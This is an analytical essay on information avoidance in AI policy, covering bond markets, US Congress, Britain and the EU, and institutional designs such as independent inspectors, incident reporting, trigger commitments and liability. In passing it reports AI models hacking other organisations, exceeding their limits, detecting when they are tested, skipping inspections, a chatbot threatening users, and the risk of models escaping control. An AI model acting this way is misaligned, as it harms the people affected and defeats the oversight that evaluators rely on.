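Andrews and Farboodi studied yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. Yields fell mostly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

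A growing fear of extinction would, by itself, have pushed yields up. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average fall in yields would mean either that investors expected consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or that they lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

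Other explanations involve neither change. For example, AI might enrich wealthy people who save much of their income, and extra saving lowers yields. The study is good evidence that investors pay attention to AI progress, but it cannot show whether they considered extinction and thought it unlikely or never considered it.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Investors may buy AI shares partly as protection, because those shares should do well if AI makes investors' other sources of income less valuable. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a 1% chance of explosive AI-driven growth is enough to make AI shares about twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares. The risk of extinction narrows this gap, because AI powerful enough to cause such growth would also be the most dangerous. Investors could therefore be fairly worried about AI and still pay high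 prices for AI shares.

### Congress and the White House

In March 2026, Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives promised that Congress would act on AI. Their stated reasons were realising AI's potential and beating China (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). Four days later, one of them, Speaker Mike Johnson, told a forum that America would win the race if its government resisted "the siren song of control" (Elkind, *Johnson says US will win AI race*, 2026).

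By August, Rep. Casar (2026) had written to Johnson to ask for immediate open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, pointing out that test models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations. Solender (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, another letter urged Johnson to cancel the House's recess.

In television interviews on 13 September, Johnson agreed that AI needed guardrails but opposed an emergency moratorium, and said that AI companies could halt their work at any time. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for "decisive action" to slow development (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Umoh noted that both men accepted that the risks were growing but disagreed about what Congress should do.

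Two days later, Johnson said the fear that AI could wipe out humanity was overstated. President Donald Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, objected to the word "hoax" but also wanted the industry to take the lead.

#### Does this show avoidance?

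Trump's posts do not fit the charge of information avoidance, which concerns people who acknowledge the danger. Someone who sincerely thinks a warning is a hoax has no reason to study it. Trump might instead call it a hoax because he wants it to be false, but nobody can establish that from the posts alone. His administration apparently has not ignored the subject. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican whose bill would create a federal programme to test advanced AI, told Roll Call he thought the administration was already doing some of this informally.

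Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people developing AI to understand its details, and he wanted them to take responsibility for its safety. But when several of them warned that AI could be catastrophic, he thought they were exaggerating. He accepted their expertise only when it supported leaving them alone, which is the pattern motivated discounting would produce.

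Johnson's position may have a more charitable explanation. He opposed government control in March, well before the September warnings, so he did not adopt that view to escape them. He also believes America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, and someone can believe that while taking AI risk seriously. One could test for motivated discounting by comparing how much evidence he demands for AI risk and for the danger of China overtaking America. The second danger is also a forecast, but Johnson spoke of it as a certain consequence of a moratorium.

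House Speaker Mike Johnson, President Trump and the heads of the leading companies met at the White House on 29 September, after Johnson had spent weeks requesting the meeting. The companies signed a voluntary accord promising strong internal controls and both internal and external review. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), Johnson describes the companies as "fiercely dedicated" to safety.

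The politician would hardly have pushed for this meeting if he had wanted to know as little as possible, but he chose to hear from people with an enormous stake in the answer. Members of both parties could have questioned them on the record in the open hearings that Casar had requested.

Each side also left the hardest decision to the other. Johnson told the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary, but Amodei's plan depends on steps that no company can take alone. Even if Johnson and Amodei shared all their information, each could still have his own reasons to do nothing.

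#### Disagreement about the bills

By mid-September, several safety bills had sponsors from both parties, but none had enough support to pass. Not every opponent dismisses the danger. Some safety advocates dislike the broadest bill, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, because it would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, supports a different bill, which would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". In July he said he was "still freaked out by AI" and could not name one law with guardrails on AI that the House Republican leadership had passed that term (Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). He had a motive to make his political opponents' record sound bad, but he is a clear case of someone who acknowledged the danger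 and then tried to do something about it.

Electoral incentives could also explain some of the delay. The warnings arrived less than two months before the midterm elections, and voters seldom reward politicians for preventing a disaster they never see.

### How legislators react to a briefing

On 16 April 2026, a House subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and policy specialists to a roundtable. Members raised many different worries, according to Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). One asked about pornographic images of real people, and another feared that an AI system with moral objections might refuse to let American forces use lethal weapons.

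Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, openly invited bad news when he asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work.

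Another member, Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, hoped that AI would cure diseases. But he said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place, and he imagined discovering ten years later that "the house is on fire."

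Frost's reaction shows that a legislator can fully take in a warning and still expect to do nothing about it. Frost, the subcommittee's leading Democrat, raised the subject himself, although according to the theory of dread, someone who feels that helpless should be more inclined to avoid it in future.

One roundtable is weak evidence about Congress as a whole, because members who dreaded the subject could have stayed away. Absent members may also have had other work, since Congress was debating surveillance powers and the war with Iran at the time. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at a policy lunch on 15 September, despite the previous week's warnings, but other business may explain that too.

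An experiment like the one with Brazilian mayors would be more informative. Researchers could offer briefings to a random half of legislators, record who attended, and compare how the two halves later voted. To distinguish avoidance from a lack of time, they could describe the briefing to some invitees as being about AI's benefits and to others as being about its dangers, then cover both subjects with everyone.

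### Britain and the European Union

The British government has spent years collecting evidence of AI's dangers. In 2023 it hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders asked for a regular scientific assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. The latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The government's AI Security Institute helps produce the report. In its tests, the institute also caught Claude Mythos 5 going beyond its intended limits.

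British ministers have sometimes sounded more cheerful than this work would suggest. In his foreword to the assessment, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, praises AI for transforming economies and hopes the research will "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. He does not use the word "risk". Forewords are ceremonial, so this is poor evidence of what he believes, and his government continued to look for bad news.

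Britain and the United States both declined to sign the joint declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but for different reasons, which a list of signatories would not show. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security.

The European Union has gone further in requiring companies to share what they know. Saeri and colleagues note that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or later. Critics could cite this delay to support Kayser-Bril's complaint about the president of the European Commission.

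However, the postponed rules mainly cover uses such as hiring and lending, so the delay is weak evidence of how European officials treat the risk of a catastrophe. The duty to report incidents is more relevant. Officials who wanted to avoid bad news would probably not require companies to report it, although they could still leave the reports unread.

### What officials cannot see

Officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A minister who waits could therefore have read all the available research and honestly concluded that she needs more.

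Better tests would help, but reliable testing has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, and that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models without raising false alarms. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. If the model often detects the test, and the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance only to about 7%, so an official who insists on the test and reads the result carefully can still learn very little.

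Saeri and colleagues also point out that regulators cannot directly see how a company identifies and manages its risks, and that large companies in most places have no confidential way to report AI incidents. California does require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but the public cannot read the reports.

The awareness condition helps separate this lack of access from avoidance. In early July 2026, a member of Congress could not have been avoiding OpenAI's alert of 27 June, because outsiders did not know it existed. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, free for anyone to read. A legislator who knew about the report, was responsible for AI policy and refused even a one-page summary would be much closer to avoiding information.

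Legislators can also obtain information that companies have not published, by holding hearings or demanding documents. Those who never try may be afraid of what they would find, but they may also lack the votes to demand it or not know what to ask for. Some do try, such as Senator Blumenthal, whose office wrote to OpenAI about the limits the company had reportedly placed on METR's investigation.

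## Which institutional designs make people look and act

The best-tested way to get honest bad news is to stop organisations from choosing and paying their own inspectors. Other designs protect people who report bad news, set the response in advance, or penalise ignorance. Fixing one step can make another worse. For example, a strict rule about how to respond to a bad test result gives people a reason not to run the test.

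### Inspectors the company does not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors often reported a figure just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For two years the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

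The researchers made these changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model would deceive its overseers. But the main lesson probably applies to AI companies too, because they have at least as much reason as factories to prefer a lenient inspector.

A draft federal law that Anthropic circulated in Congress would leave much of the Gujarat problem in place. Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), outside evaluators would have to check AI companies' models and register with the Commerce Department. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided that payment did not depend on the result. A company therefore couldn't pay for a favorable result directly, but it could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following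 year.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could also certify themselves under Anthropic's draft bill. He prefers Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, partly because it sets standards for evaluators. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, much as the Gujarat auditors did.

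Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator with this access could have asked what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June 2026, a question that METR's agreement with the company excluded. The evaluator would still need some protection against losing access after an unwelcome report.

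#### Tests that nobody wants a bank to fail

In spring 2009, American regulators estimated how much the country's 19 largest banks would lose if the recession got worse. They published the results for each bank and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Investors became more confident in the banks, though the government was also taking many other steps to rescue them at the time.

European regulators tested 91 banks in 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within months the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test had left out most of the banks' potential losses on government bonds, which investors feared most.

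One likely reason for the difference is that the American government had promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own, while Europe had no common fund. A regulator who cannot help a bank that fails its test has an incentive to make the test easy. Someone designing a test for AI models has a similar incentive if the government has no plan for dealing with a dangerous model that fails.

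### Reporting accidents that nearly happened

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines did not hear about it.

Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the US aviation regulator, which could suspend their licences. The regulator therefore set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from each report and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

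NASA has received well over a million reports, so the promise of confidentiality evidently persuades many people to write. It is harder to estimate how many lives the reporting system has saved, because flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons, and there was no comparable group of airlines without the system.

AI companies could use something similar. A prompt, confidential warning about Gemini's intrusions in May 2026 might have led OpenAI to watch its own tests more closely before the Hugging Face break-in.

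Existing AI laws mostly require companies to report incidents to an authority that may punish them, whereas NASA takes reports from individuals and has no power to punish them. Compulsory reports are better for holding a company responsible, but they cover only incidents the company has noticed and classified as serious. Under a system like NASA's, an engineer could report a near miss to a neutral body even if her manager thought it unimportant.

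### Publishing figures that people can compare

Since 2013, companies incorporated in Britain and listed on major stock exchanges have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rule did not require them to emit less, but *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that they cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

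Downar and colleagues used verified emissions records from individual power stations, steel mills and other sites, covering ten years around the change, so they did not have to rely on the companies' own accounts. Emissions also fell by 10% relative to sales, so the companies had not simply shrunk. However, the records covered only Europe, and some companies may have moved their most polluting work elsewhere.

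The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of Downar and colleagues' paper estimated a cut of 14% to 18%, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found a cut of about 16%. The 8% figure is the safest of these, because Jouvenot and Krueger relied on voluntary reports and outside estimates.

The companies already had to report the emissions of each European site to a public register, so their managers almost certainly knew about them. The new rule put a single total where investors and journalists would see it, and Downar and colleagues compare the effect to a pillory. The study is therefore good evidence that publicity makes people act on what they already know, but little evidence that it makes them look for new information.

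#### Why the French rule did less

France required a similar report from every company with more than 500 employees. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) found that only 53% of 2,124 eligible private companies filed even one report between 2014 and 2021. Companies in the most polluting industries were less likely to file.

The fine for breaking the law was small, at first €1,500 and then €10,000 from 2019, and Bourveau and colleagues found no sign that anyone was actively enforcing the law. Companies posted their reports on the website of a little-known agency. Nearly all the companies that filed had a plan to reduce emissions, but three-quarters of the plans for direct emissions contained no numbers, and only 2% of companies mentioned an outside audit.

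Saeri and colleagues cite the British result in arguing that large companies should have to report on a standard set of AI risks and state what they are doing about each. Today's main international framework for AI developers is voluntary, and nobody verifies their answers. But an AI rule could easily end up like the French one. Companies' carbon dioxide emissions can be compared in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model escapes control. A company could therefore publish a long, accurate report that tells readers nothing useful.

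Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think governments should start with rules that produce evidence. They are replying to people who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. If companies hold most of that evidence and may keep it to themselves, governments could wait for it indefinitely. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. The paper lists 15 aims for rules that produce evidence and finds that seven governments, including those of the US, China and the EU, could do much more to meet them.

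This argument is convincing for measures like testing and reporting, because a government loses little by adopting them if the danger turns out to be small. It is much less convincing for a measure like a ban, where the loss would be larger. Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise also support testing and incident reports, so the two sides disagree less about the next step than their rhetoric suggests.

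### Protecting the person who brings bad news

Employees often know about a problem long before outsiders do, but reporting it can ruin their careers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Of the identifiable employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

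Paying whistleblowers seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Such a reward would also be hard to offer for AI safety, because preventing a disaster recovers no money to share, and the engineer who prevented it may never be able to prove that it would have happened.

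California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, bars companies from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer outside that group who builds models and notices a danger by chance may have to rely on weaker general laws. Even a protected employee can get into trouble over how she shares information. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers over how they had shared information.

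Organisations can also make disagreement a normal part of meetings. Groups of managers were less one-sided in what they chose to read when their members really disagreed. In a later experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, appointing a devil's advocate helped less. This makes sense, since colleagues can discount an argument when they know someone was told to make it. A company would probably gain more by hiring a few senior people who really doubt its plans, but those people may not want the job.

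### Promises to stop

A trigger commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated finding appears. Such commitments can work for individuals. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman let smokers in the Philippines deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% of the smokers accepted the offer. But a year after the offer, smokers who had received it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test than those who had not.

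The evidence on companies is less encouraging. Since the early 1990s, American regulators have had to take increasingly strict steps as a bank's capital falls past fixed levels. After the 2008 crisis, the US Government Accountability Office found that this rule had not prevented widespread losses. Capital tends to fall only after a bank's loans have gone bad, so the requirement to act often came too late.

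The AI companies wrote their own triggers, and their wording changed as the race intensified.

| Date | What the companies promised or changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. |
| December 2023 | OpenAI promised not to release a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards, and not to keep developing one that it rated "critical". |
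| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define intolerable risks, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep it below that level. |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its next level of security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that level. |
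| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. It promised regular risk reports instead, and a delay if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. |

These rules did have some effect. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But it still released the model, and the rules have mostly led companies to add safeguards.

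Competition explains the changes better than information avoidance does. OpenAI's 2025 exception refers to rivals, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the 2026 change by arguing that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop while others raced ahead. The companies could accept every bad test result and still want these changes. But a promise is a weak commitment if the company that made it can rewrite it just before it becomes hard to keep, which the smokers could not do after making their deposits.

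Amodei now wants the law to set some of the limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported Anthropic's recent training delay. The delay shows that a company can slow down voluntarily, but the company remains free to decide whether to do so again.

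#### A trigger that a court would have to pull

Anthropic's draft law would allow the government to act against a dangerous model, but the conditions are hard to meet. Stanciuc reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) likewise describes a power to act only against imminent risks.

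The word "imminent" may matter more than the expected number of casualties. A court might decide that a model with a 1% chance of killing a million people at some unknown date was not an imminent danger, even though it would kill 10,000 people on average. A planned attack almost certain to injure 51 people next week would qualify, although its expected casualties are about 200 times lower.

The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Other agencies and state officials could not suspend a model. But Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

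*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that officials could abuse a power to halt models. Cimino added that the bill's thresholds came from California law and may need to be stricter. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because a wrongly blocked model can go back on sale, but an escaped one may be impossible to recover.

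Mowshowitz has the better argument when the possible harm is permanent. Cimino's worry is still reasonable, because an official who could block any model immediately could also use the threat to punish a company for political reasons. A short block that expires unless a court approves it would address much of both problems.

### Making ignorance expensive

American courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as though they knew it. The Supreme Court set out the test for this doctrine, called willful blindness, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

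In the case, a company called Pentalpha bought a French competitor's deep fryer in Hong Kong, copied it and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lawyer found nothing. The court decided that Pentalpha had deliberately avoided learning about the patent.

An AI executive could probably meet this test only for a fairly specific fact. An executive who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% does not think it highly probable. But if she strongly suspected that her company's agents had been getting onto the internet, and ordered staff to delete the records without reading them, she would be much closer to Pentalpha. Carelessness or failing to ask would not be enough.

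Directors have a broader duty to look. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are incorporated in Delaware, where a board must try in good faith to set up a way of monitoring the company's central risks and must not knowingly ignore signs of trouble. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly outbreak of listeria. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety.

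Blue Bell's case gives boards good reason to put AI safety on their agendas. But shareholders seldom win such cases, and a board can often satisfy the duty with a committee that meets regularly and asks few questions. Any damages usually go to the company, not to the people it harmed. There is little evidence that the duty has made companies safer, and nobody could enforce it after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the courts.

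#### When the law rewards not testing

Liability can also encourage the ignorance it is supposed to prevent. Americans who sell or rent out older homes have to disclose any lead paint they know about, but federal law generally doesn't require them to test for it. An owner who never tests can honestly write that she doesn't know, and she avoids the risk of finding lead and having to tell every future buyer.

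Suppose a company's product has a 10% chance of a hidden defect, and a free test would reveal it. Fixing the defect would cost 30. The company would pay 20 in damages for selling a defective product unknowingly, or 100 if it knew about the defect.

| | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|
| It tests and fixes any defect | 3 |
| It does not test, and pays less because it did not know | 2 |
| It does not test, and pays as though it had known | 10 |

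Because ignorance lowers the damages it would owe, the company saves money by refusing even a free test. Its executives need not feel any dread or guilt, though an outsider could easily think they did. If courts charge the company for whatever a reasonable test would have found, refusing the test no longer lowers its damages.

Legislators can avoid the problem by making the test compulsory or by reducing penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered such reductions since the 1990s. Without such a rule, an AI company's lawyers may advise it not to study whether its models can escape control. Triggers that require action after a bad finding can also discourage testing. For example, OpenAI's o3 skipped many free inspections when a bad finding might cancel the launch.

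### Giving people something to do

The theory of dread suggests that people will face bad news more readily if they can act on it. Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2023) tested this with 2,031 people in India in *Strategic Ignorance and Perceived Control*. Everyone read about the dangers of air pollution. A randomly chosen group also read a list of effective ways to protect themselves, such as masks, air purifiers and better ventilation (UZH Department of Economics, *The Comfort of Not Knowing*). Each person then chose whether to learn how many years of life pollution takes from the average person in their area.

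The list did not significantly change how many people declined the information, though only 8% of those who had not seen it declined, which left little room for improvement. It did help people remember the bad news. After a short unrelated task, 27% of those without the list could not recall the figure, compared with 20% of those with it.

The list had more effect on optimists, who had thought the air in their district was unusually good. It made them less likely to decline the information and more likely to remember it. In the same experiment with 2,272 Americans, the list had no overall effect, but it again helped optimists remember the information.

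The AEA RCT Registry entry for the experiment lists both avoidance and memory as subjects of study, but the abstract of the published paper, *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action* (Balietti, Budjan and colleagues, 2026), reports an improvement only in recall. The university's summary suggests that people are more willing to face difficult information when they can act, which the experiment did not find for the sample as a whole. Participants who forgot a number within minutes may also have been inattentive, as Balietti and colleagues acknowledge.

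#### Why optimists should respond most

Balietti and colleagues use a model in which a person suffers twice from a loss, once while expecting it and once when it happens. Before deciding whether to look, she already believes that the loss will be of a certain size. She is indifferent between looking and not looking when that belief equals

(E[Z] − kE[Z²]) / (1 − kE[Z]), where k = γ²/2C

Here Z is the true loss, E[Z] is its average, γ is the fraction of the loss she thinks she could prevent with full effort, and C is the cost of that effort. If she believes the loss is smaller than this, she prefers not to know.

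Suppose pollution is equally likely to shorten her life by two or six years, and C is 4. If she thinks protection is useless, she avoids the news whenever she expects to lose less than four years. If she thinks full effort would prevent the whole loss, she avoids it only when she expects to lose less than three years. The list should therefore change the mind of someone who expects to lose 3.5 years, but not of someone who expects to lose one year.

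For an AI company, this suggests that a report on a dangerous fault should also describe what the reader can do about it. Doing so takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, especially when the reader is an executive who starts out fairly optimistic. It helps much less when the finding is that nobody can control such systems at all, because the only action left may be to stop. Inventing a remedy in that case would make the report easier to read but would mislead the reader.

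Small changes to how people receive information may do more than a list of remedies. Tiny payments brought many more Malawians in for their HIV results, and players in the wiggle room game looked far more often when they had to decide explicitly whether to look. Linh Vu, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, recommends making the ethical choice the default. She also suggests using less moral language so that people feel less need to protect their self-image, though she notes that this needs more testing. A company could put every serious safety result on the agenda automatically, so that an executive who did not want to discuss one would have to remove it in front of colleagues.

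### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that fix some of these steps. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act already placed duties on developers of the most powerful models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
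|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Not required | Not required | The Commission can test models or appoint experts to do so | Required, by evaluators who certify themselves |
| Urgent reports | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents without undue delay | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
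| Publication | Safety plan, and a report on each new frontier model | Similar to California's | Mostly documents for regulators | Would override state disclosure rules |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who work on catastrophic risks | General state law | EU whistleblower law | Left to the states |
| Stopping a model | No power to block one | No power to block one | The Commission can restrict or withdraw one | The Commerce Department must ask a court |

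SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety plan and, if it makes an important change, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is useful, but the company still writes the plan, so it can comply by setting itself an easy rule. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is trivial to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

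The EU has the strongest powers and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its law requires developers to test their models for serious risks, which weakens their incentive to stay ignorant. But the powers are only a few months old, and their effect will depend on whether officials have the skill and courage to use them.

Anthropic's draft goes further than California's law on outside testing and on blocking models. It might still leave Americans with less protection, because it would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and would not let the Commerce Department set or update standards for evaluators. Cimino has promised to revise the wording so that states keep a role in setting those standards and in ensuring that a company can shut down its models.

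### Which designs have the best evidence

The designs below rank higher if researchers have compared people who had them with similar people who did not, and if people's behavior changed, not only what they reported.

| Design | Best evidence | Does it help with a race? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors the company does not choose or pay | A randomised trial in which false passes fell by 80% and pollution fell too | Partly, if every rival has to take the same tests |
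| Prominent disclosure of a verified figure | Emissions fell by about 8% compared with similar companies | A little, if customers or investors punish the worst |
| Bad news paired with useful actions | Randomised trials in which optimists remembered more, with little effect on avoidance overall | No |
| Real dissent and rewards for whistleblowers | Experiments with managers, and a comparison of fraud cases across industries | No |
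| Confidential incident reports | Decades of use in aviation, with no comparison group | A little, since rivals can learn from one another's mistakes |
| Trigger commitments | A small benefit for smokers, late action on failing banks, and AI promises that companies rewrote | Yes, but only if they bind every rival |
| Liability for ignorance | Court decisions, with little evidence of safer conduct | A little, if every rival faces the same liability |

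This ranking would change if the problem were mainly a race between companies. A chief executive who learns from an honest inspector that her model is dangerous may still release it if she expects a rival to release something worse. A compulsory test helps more than a voluntary one because it delays every company by the same few weeks. A trigger that binds all companies would help most, although the evidence for triggers is among the weakest so far.

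No American law can bind developers in China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and relies mainly on measures that democratic countries could take on their own.

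Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to control much more capable systems. If it takes a year or two, the American lead might last long enough, and good domestic rules could be mostly sufficient. If it takes ten years, even perfect inspectors in every American company would mainly give company leaders a more accurate account of a danger they could not remove alone.
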